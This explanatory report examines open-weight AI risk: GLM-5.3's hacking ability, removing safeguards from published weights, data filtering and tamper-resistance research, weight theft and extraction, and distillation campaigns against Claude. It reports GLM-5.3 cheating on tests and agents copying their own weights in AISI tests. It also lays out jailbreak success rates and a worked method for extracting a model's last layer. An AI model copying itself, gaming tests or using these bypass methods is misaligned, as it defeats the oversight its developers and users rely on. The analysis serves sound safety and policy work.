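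OpenAI was testing its own model, and the result helped justify a release it had planned. But the design is sound, and more demanding than a refusal test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was limited, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. They also didn't train the rival open models in the same way, which may make gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it is. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

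### GLM-5.3

A year later, attackers no longer had to add hacking ability to a model themselves. The Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 for Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. On ExploitBench, which asks for working attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 completed four and Mythos Preview six, too few for the difference to mean much. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1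 Flash completed none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly, and in one session it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer, as Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

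How close GLM-5.3 comes to the best hosted models depends on who ran the tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and Anthropic both ran ExploitBench, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains why their scores look very different. Z.ai's scores come from a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen.

| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
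| Anthropic | 12% | 14% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Complete attacks as a share of all attempts |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US result) | Best of three attempts at each task, with partial credit |
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | The company's own figures, which nobody has independently verified |

Vonk reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models but called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular later also recorded successes in multistage attacks, but caught the model breaking instructions in separate tests, which is a reason to treat any single score with some caution.

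Anthropic tried three ways of getting past a published model's safeguards in a simulated setting. A false cover story got the unaltered model to take part in harmful work 64% of the time, and interfering with its reasoning raised this to 92%. After the researchers edited the refusals out of the weights, it took part every time. *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese trade-press article from ITmedia, warns that these percentages come from different conditions. They therefore don't give a single failure rate.

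Editing GLM-5.3's weights took about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time and cost roughly $4,400. The altered model refused about 2%, 3% and 12% of requests on three standard collections of harmful requests. It matched the original on science questions and scored only a few per cent lower on some of the cyber tests. Vonk cites a footnote by Anthropic estimating that a team with previous experience would need about $1,200. Even if GLM-5.3 had cost only $10 million to train, $4,400 would be less than 0.05% of the training cost.

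Running GLM-5.3 is a bigger obstacle than editing it to remove the safeguards, because it needs data-centre hardware, though people without any could use a service that somebody else sets up. The editing only has to be done once, and altered copies were online within days of the release.

Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, but only the cover story was a like-for-like test. Outsiders can't edit Claude's weights, and Anthropic's interface doesn't let them interfere with its reasoning in the way that worked on GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3, as released, refused plainly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. Much of Claude's advantage therefore comes from keeping its weights on Anthropic's servers, a protection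 Z.ai gave up when it published GLM-5.3's weights.

### Hosted models get bypassed too

Defenders of open release can fairly reply that people often get around the safeguards of hosted models too, sometimes with just a cleverly phrased request. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A hosted model may also be more capable than any open one, so a single successful bypass could be more useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as their biology benchmark because a determined attacker might be able to get the same help from the hosted model.

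The bypasses differ in how long they last and whether anyone notices them. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts it caught, and used what it had learnt to strengthen its safeguards. An attacker who has edited the weights of an open model never has to bypass its safeguards again, and can give the edited model to people who couldn't have made the changes themselves.

Strict safeguards can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading hosted models to work out what had happened. The models' safeguards wrongly classified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News, so the company turned to open-weight models.

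## Can a model be built so that tampering fails or copies expire?

No developer is known to have published a leading model that withstands determined tampering, or one whose copies stop working on command. Casper and colleagues doubt that a model can be strictly tamper-proof, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think a defence can only make tampering laborious.

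Researchers have had some success at this, mostly by acting before the model is finished. They have had less success so far with treating the finished model so that its dangerous knowledge is hard to restore, or with locking the file so that it runs only with permission.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data so that the weights never contain hazardous knowledge, which refusal training would leave in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The models differed mainly in how strictly the researchers had filtered the data.

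The filter had two stages. First, an existing AI model extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics close to biological weapons, and a simple program searched every training document for those terms. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms passed the filter. This stage cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier then classified the rest by whether they were about the hazardous topics or only mentioned a pathogen in passing.

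The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre graphics processors, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per processor-hour. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model did.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. This also removed a good deal of harmless biology, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to miss as little harmful material as possible.

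The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about facts that border on weapons work but are fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, when blind guessing would score 25%, so they threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

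The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the same kind of documents they had filtered out. The longest attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training.

The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But it soon stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles containing no hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions didn't change, presumably because these models had no hidden knowledge for the training to restore.

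### What a filtered model can still do

A model that has never learnt a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. A user could get the same effect by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search engine.

The paper points out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. That's partly reassuring, but people often use language models because they don't understand a document they have found.

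Circuit breaking helped with this problem. Models with both defences resisted answering even when given the abstract, and they did best overall across the attacks. But fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract defeated every combination the researchers tried.

They also tried teaching the model false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

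### How much is 10,000 steps?

This is a lot by the standards of earlier defences, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't much in absolute terms. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can usually run several thousand more for very little money. The researchers put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. The documents and questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in.

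*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. The UK AI Security Institute contributed researchers to both papers, so the estimate does not come from a rival group.

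Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Such models are small, useful for medicine and usually open-weight. The developers of two of them, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins, and the effect grew with model size.

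Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. Having to find the missing data offers little protection in a case like this, because scientists keep protein sequences in public databases. How long a filter lasts therefore depends partly on how easily people can get the missing material.

### Why filtering didn't help gpt-oss

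OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. It reused GPT-4o's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and roughly halved the data from several biology collections.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the reduction had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but was trained without the same reduction. They first trained both models not to refuse requests. If the reduction had worked, o4-mini should have done better at biology, but the two models scored about the same.

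This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. A fact that appears in 200 documents will still appear in about 100 after a developer halves the collection, and a model may need far fewer than that to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove all the relevant documents. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of the filter from GPT-4o, since Wallace and colleagues didn't test a version of gpt-oss without it. gpt-oss and o4-mini probably differ in other ways that affect biology scores, too.

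Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering training data may depend on how a developer does it, and complain that companies rarely publish how much they removed. Until companies do, outsiders can learn very little from a statement that a company filtered its data.

Wallace and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring, because if doubling the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding more. But they warn that restoring the documents that the hazard filter removed might help an attacker more than the researchers' own training did.

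### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. Nobody works out the properties of a particular virus from general knowledge, so a model that hasn't read about them won't know them.

Filtering training data works less well for general tendencies. Filtering out toxic text, for example, has sometimes produced models that were easier to trick, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the first *International AI Safety Report*, likewise suggests that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

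Hacking is complex, but much of the knowledge it requires isn't specific to it. To attack a program, a model has to read code, find a mistake and work out what the mistake allows. A good programming assistant routinely does the first two. If a developer removed tutorials on breaking into computers from the training data, the model would lose some techniques. But it would still learn to find bugs from millions of ordinary programs and bug reports, which the developer couldn't remove without ruining the model as a programming assistant.

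Defenders also need to understand attacks to fix the flaws. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity among the skills that filtering may be unable to separate. Bengio and colleagues note that the problem is also commercial, because customers pay for strong coding ability.

Since gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it lacked general skills, a later model that handles long tasks better could be better at hacking even if nobody trains it to hack.

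Dangerous knowledge of biology can't be perfectly separated from useful knowledge either. A filter strict enough to stop a weapon-maker will also remove things a vaccine researcher wants to know. But a model can be an excellent programmer, translator or tutor without knowing much about viruses, so the developer gives up less by filtering out virology.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Most developers would prefer a defence they can apply to a finished model, because training a new one is expensive. One such defence is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge. A common method pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text towards random values while trying to leave its response to other text unchanged.

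After unlearning, a model does badly on questions about the hazardous subject, but the knowledge is often still there. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Bengio and colleagues also report that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that such attacks take minutes.

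### Training against a simulated attacker

If fine-tuning undoes a defence, the developer can rehearse the fine-tuning and train the model to withstand it. In its general form, the developer looks for the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

L_keep(θ) + λ × average over attacks a of L_block(a(θ))

Each simulated attack starts from the developer's weights, θ₀ = θ, and repeats the following step K times:

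θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η × ∇L_attack(θₖ)

The terms mean:

- **θ** is the full set of weights that the developer plans to publish.
- **L_keep(θ)** measures how badly the model does at ordinary work. It stops the developer from "protecting" the model by making it useless.
- **L_attack** measures how badly the model does at what the attacker wants. Its gradient, ∇L_attack, is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest, so the attacker moves the other way.
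- **η** is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.
- **a(θ)** stands for the weights after the attack is over.
- **L_block(a(θ))** is small if the attacked model still does badly on the hazardous subject.
- **λ** sets how much ordinary usefulness the developer will trade for resistance.

In each round, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, measures how much hazardous ability the copy has recovered, and adjusts the original so that the next attack recovers less. The adjustment is difficult because the developer can change only the starting weights but wants to improve the weights that result from K steps of fine-tuning. Calculating exactly how a change to the starting weights affects the later ones takes a great deal of computation for a large model.

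Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied this idea to large language models in 2024 with a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). They avoided the compute-intensive calculation by computing the correction at the attacked weights and applying it directly to the original weights. They simulated fairly short attacks during training and reported that the protection withstood much longer ones, which would have been a breakthrough.

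O'Brien and colleagues cite two later independent evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and the protected model became less fluent and worse at unrelated subjects. One of these, by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), showed that even the order of the attacker's training examples could determine whether an attack on this kind of defence worked. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run, so *Deep Ignorance* doesn't directly show how much better filtering is than TAR.

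The formula helps to explain the disappointing results. The developer minimises an *average* over the rehearsed attacks, but a real attacker can try many attacks and keep the best. A model could do well against 99 of 100 attacks and still offer almost no protection, because the attacker needs only the hundredth. The developer would have to defend against the worst attack that anyone has the means to carry out, including kinds nobody has thought of yet.

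### Suppressing knowledge during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training data most related to it. They trained the model on the rest, but every 50 steps they took a step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

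They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on everything. This table gives the counts in millions of tokens.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
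| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Unlearning after training added little protection at any model size. Suppression during training added more as the models grew, and at a billion weights the attack took about 20 times as long as it did with filtering alone. The models lost some knowledge of biology along with the medical knowledge, but not much general ability.

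Even twenty times as much training is still very little, since by a standard estimate a modern data-centre processor can train a model of that size on two million tokens in less than a minute. The trend is more interesting than the amount, but the evidence for it comes from four small models, and the researchers used gentler suppression on the largest one.

The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* don't show that its defence is stronger, because the two papers used different criteria for a successful attack. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* had to make a model answer difficult questions correctly, whereas Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once the model could predict medical text well.

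A related approach concentrates hazardous knowledge in one part of the model during training, and the developer removes that part before release. One training run then produces both a safer version to publish and a complete version for trusted users. Tse and colleagues caution that researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

### What a fair test has to vary

One failed attack does not show that a model will resist others, so testers should vary at least four things before anyone calls the model tamper-resistant.

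First, they should vary the data by fine-tuning on hazardous material, related but legal material, and unrelated text, since any of these may undo a defence. They should also vary the amount and order of the data.

Tests of tamper resistance should keep adding training steps until the removed ability comes back, as Maiwald and colleagues did, because stopping earlier leaves more room for interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps and described their models as resistant up to that point. Maiwald and colleagues cite 10,000 as the most steps needed to recover what the filter removed.

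A defence that stops an attacker who fine-tunes at a low learning rate can fail at a higher one. Glarou and Jaggi let their simulated attacker use whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for their fine-tuning attacks, so a better-tuned attack might have needed fewer training steps.

Finally, testers should try different types of change. An attacker can retrain all the weights, add a small trainable part, edit or delete weights directly, compress the model or merge it with another. Tse and colleagues say that current defences typically fail against at least one of these. The *Deep Ignorance* tests suggest that testers should also combine attacks, because fine-tuning a model and also supplying it with a document beat defences that had survived one or the other.

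Testers also need to check how the defence has affected the model's ordinary abilities, because a model that can't write a coherent paragraph will be hard to misuse.

### Weights that need permission to run

All these defences try to limit what a copy can do. A true technical recall would stop the copy from working.

The most complete design uses encryption. The developer publishes the weights encrypted and keeps the key on a server. A user's graphics processor uses a secret built in by its manufacturer to prove that it is an approved chip running approved software. If the proof is valid, the server sends the key to a protected area of the chip, which decrypts the weights and uses them there. The machine's owner can send questions and get answers without seeing the weights. If the developer stops providing keys, the remaining encrypted copies can't be decrypted, however many exist.

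An expiring licence puts a time limit on the key, which might last for 30 days before the chip needs a new one. This works only with encrypted weights, because anyone who has readable weights can run them with a program that doesn't check the date. A digital signature can't enforce the date, because a changed file can still run even if the signature reveals the change.

The third idea is a model that resists retraining. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023, though the name is misleading because nothing gets deleted. They trained a small language model with a simulated attacker, much as TAR later did. The resulting model could sort biographies by profession but was hard to adapt to identifying the subject's gender.

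The entries on leading models in this table reflect what developers have made public.

| Design | What it assumes | What defeats it | Use in leading published models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights on approved chips | The chips keep their secrets, and no readable copy exists anywhere else | Getting the key or the readable weights out of one machine, or stealing them from the developer | None known |
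| Keys that expire | All of that, plus a clock the user can't change and a server that stays online | One readable copy made before the deadline | None known |
| Models that resist retraining | The attacker will use methods similar to those in the rehearsal | A different type of change, more training, or a fresh model trained on the protected one's answers | None known |

Tse and colleagues call the cryptographic approach conceptually promising but say nobody has demonstrated it for a frontier model. Its parts do exist, and cloud companies already rent out processors with protected areas, mainly to customers with confidential data.

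But a cloud company guards its buildings, while people who download a model have physical access to the machine running it and as much time as they like. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Manufacturers will improve their chips, but attackers will presumably also get better at breaking them.

Suppose that 1,000 machines hold an encrypted model and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the readable weights. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The leaked copy is then like any other published file. Encryption would work much better for a model sent to ten inspected data centres than for one that anybody can download.

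It would also take away much of what people want from open weights. Users could still keep their data on site, but they would depend on the developer's server, couldn't inspect the weights and could adapt the model only in ways the developer allowed. The model would be closer to a hosted model running on the customer's premises than to an open-weight one. This may still be a reasonable compromise if the developer would otherwise not release the model at all.

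### By how much, and for whom?

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used to train the model. At the same ratio, undoing the filter on a model that cost $100 million to train would cost roughly $55,000. That would deter a curious teenager but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

Nobody knows whether the share stays the same for larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found, encouragingly, that it rose with size in protein models, but an earlier study of language models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), found no such rise. That study still concludes that filtering is the safer option while defences added after training remain so weak.

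The attacker needs skill and suitable data as well as computing power, and in biology skill and data may be the larger obstacles. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on whatever they can download, from skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources comparable to a model developer's. A defence that costs $50,000 to undo stops nearly all ordinary users from undoing it themselves.

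People who can't remove the defence themselves can still download a copy that a professional team has altered. Unless websites can keep that copy hard to find, removing the defence has to be hard enough to deter every group that could do it and would share the result. A model that has had dangerous knowledge restored may spread less freely than an uncensored one, because a group that has spent months collecting dangerous data has some reason to keep it to itself, but that is a guess about people's motives.

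Filtering also disadvantages some legitimate users. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses needs the knowledge that filtering removes, so it has to restore that knowledge or use another model. Most users lose little from filtering, which makes it easier to reconcile with open release than a lock that leaves everyone dependent on the developer.

Filtering also can't make an attacker's task harder than it would be with their next best option. If another developer publishes an equally capable unfiltered model, the attacker can use that instead. Filtering therefore protects people most when the filtered model is much more capable than the unfiltered alternatives, or when other developers filter theirs too.

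## How can a model that was never published get out of its developer's hands?

The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers, which avoids the problem of protecting them after publication. An outsider can still steal the file, copy a model from a phone, work out part of a model from its answers, or train another model on those answers. How much of the model the outsider gets depends on the method.

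| Route | What the outsider gets | What the outsider doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights from a server | The whole model | The safeguards around it |
| Extracting a model from a phone or app | Usually a whole model, but a small one | The larger models on the developer's servers |
| Calculating weights from the model's answers | The model's internal width and, at best, its last layer | Every other layer |
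| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Any of the original weights |

### Stealing the file

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can do whatever someone who downloads an open-weight model can do, including removing its refusals. Theft is worse than publication in one way. When a developer publishes a model, defenders get it too, and everyone knows it is available. A thief could use a stolen model for months before anyone else found out.

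*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker could steal an unpublished model. They fall into nine categories, which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises in *Picking AI's Brain*. Four are mostly ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, using stolen passwords, breaking the system that decides who may open which files, and getting around that system altogether. Attackers can also reach networks or stored data indirectly, enter a building and tamper with equipment, or plant something in hardware or software that the developer buys. They can bribe or threaten an employee. The last category covers weaknesses specific to AI, such as flaws in the specialised software that runs models.

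The researchers also defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. The resources in the table are roughly the most that such an attacker would put into one operation.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
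| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require what any careful company does, such as installing updates promptly and asking for more than a password at login. The measures at higher levels hinder research because they allow far fewer people and machines to access the weights. Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

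Because the file of weights is large, a developer can slow its theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold it. At a megabyte per second, a file the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days to copy, but the machines could still send text to a couple of thousand users at once.

Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. The standard is meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. It roughly matches RAND's level 3, but without protection against the insiders who are hardest to stop.

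Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets. In 2025 it recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. We can't tell from these recommendations what level Google has achieved. OpenAI describes its security measures without placing itself on RAND's scale. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's conclusion about level 5 as an example of protection that a company can't achieve alone.

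In July 2026 RAND extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the know-how that would let a rival train a similar model without stealing one. Such know-how is harder to protect than a file because it is spread across many people and documents. RAND wrote that the lower levels are close to practices that "most frontier AI developers might already be implementing". Outsiders can't be much more certain, because they mostly rely on what companies choose to disclose.

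No frontier developer has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of one of its leading hosted models. This is limited reassurance, because a thief would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer may not have noticed.

Lesser models have got out. In October 2022 someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image generation, and its private image model was soon circulating on BitTorrent. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an older language model that Mistral had shared for early access, Mistral's chief executive confirmed. As in the LLaMA leak, nobody had to break in. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets, though his files concerned chips and data-centre software, not weights. Apart from the NovelAI break-in, these cases suggest that developers should worry at least as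 much about people who already have access as about hackers.

An AI agent could in principle act as the insider and copy its own weights. The UK AI Security Institute tested the steps this would take separately in 2025. The models it tested, which are now well out of date, could copy weights out of systems with simple protections and set up rented servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep their copies running.

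### Copying a model off a phone

Someone who wants a model that runs on a phone doesn't have to break into a company, because the file is already on a device they own. The app's maker can encrypt the file, but the app has to decrypt it to run the model, and a person who controls the phone can often read the decrypted model from memory.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), by Sun, Sun and colleagues, searched 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran AI models on the phone. In 41% of these, the model had no protection. The researchers then tried fairly simple techniques on a sample of apps that did protect their models, and extracted the models from about two-thirds of them. Most were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards.

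Protection doesn't seem to have improved much since. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) automated the extraction and tried it on 1,511 leading apps from Google's store. They extracted and reused models from 1,250 of them (83%). That percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because Ren and colleagues counted every app they could extract a model from, whether or not its maker had tried to protect the model.

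These are mainly small models that do one job, but phones and browsers now come with general language models too. In 2024, users copied the compressed weights of Gemini Nano out of a test version of the Chrome browser and put them on Hugging Face. Google supplies this small model for use on people's own devices, but had never released its weights openly.

Locking the model inside a special chip makes extraction much harder, though the chip can still leak information. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024) measured the electromagnetic signals from a small Google AI processor while it ran various models, and worked out how each layer was built, including its type and size, with 99.91% accuracy. They didn't recover the weights, so someone using their method would still have to train a model of that design.

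A manufacturer that puts a model on millions of phones should probably assume that somebody will extract it, and test the model as if it were publishing the weights. The risk of extraction is tolerable for a model of a few billion weights, but putting a model on phones would be a poor way to distribute one that the company considers too dangerous to publish.

### Working out a layer from the answers

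A hosted model's answers reveal a little about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer from each of two commercial models using only the API.

To choose its next word, a language model reduces the text so far to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer turns the hidden state into a score for every word the model knows, and a higher score makes a word more likely. If **g** is the hidden state and **W** holds the last layer's weights, with one row per word, then the scores are

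z = W × g

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five words and a width of two. The columns on the right show its scores after three prompts.

| Word | Weights in W | Prompt A, g = (3, 1) | Prompt B, g = (1, 2) | Prompt C, g = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| cat | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| dog | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| sat | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ran | −1, 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |

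For "dog" after prompt A, for instance, the score is 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4.

An attacker sees the three columns of scores but neither the weights nor the hidden states. In every row, the score for C equals the score for A minus the score for B. This would be very unlikely if the model could set its five scores independently. It happens because the hidden state contains only two numbers, so every possible set of scores lies in a single plane within the five-dimensional space. Any further prompt would also produce a mixture of A and B, so the attacker can conclude that the width is two.

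The attacker can also build a substitute for the last layer by putting columns A and B side by side. Call this table W′. It is related to the real layer by

W′ = W × G, where G has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2).

A model that used W′, with its hidden states changed to match, would give exactly the same scores as the original. For prompt C, its hidden state would be (1, −1), meaning one lot of A minus one lot of B. The attacker can't tell from the answers whether the developer's file contains W or W′, however many questions they ask, so they have recovered the layer only "up to a transformation".

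On a real model the calculation involves thousands of dimensions, and because of rounding errors no set of scores is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that ranks the independent directions in a set of data by how much the data vary along each. Once the number of directions passes the model's true width, the variation falls sharply, because only rounding error remains.

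Commercial APIs also don't return every score. OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only a few of the most likely words, but it let customers make chosen words more or less likely. By combining these features over many requests, the researchers could reconstruct the other scores.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and showed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000. The method also worked on Google's PaLM 2. They told the companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

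The last layer is a small part of a model. The smallest LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments and a width of 4,096, so its last layer contains about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. In the largest LLaMA model, the share is only 0.4%. The other layers also transform the numbers in ways that simple algebra can't undo. Someone with only the last layer can't run the model, because they can't produce the hidden states that go into that layer. The attack reveals a trade secret and gives a clue to the model's size, but it doesn't come close to copying the model.

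### Training another model on the answers

A rival that mainly wants a model's abilities doesn't need its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to predict them. It can also have the stronger model grade answers from the rival's model, and reward the ones that get good marks. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone distill that model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distilling a hosted model gets around all the security that protects its weights.

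According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax secretly trained their own models on Claude's outputs. They generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

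Each prompt looked harmless on its own. A typical one was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign still in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

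By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. The later counts for DeepSeek and Z.ai below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The columns cover different periods, so they don't show rates of growth.

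| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not among the companies accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not among the companies accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |
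| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named among the seven |

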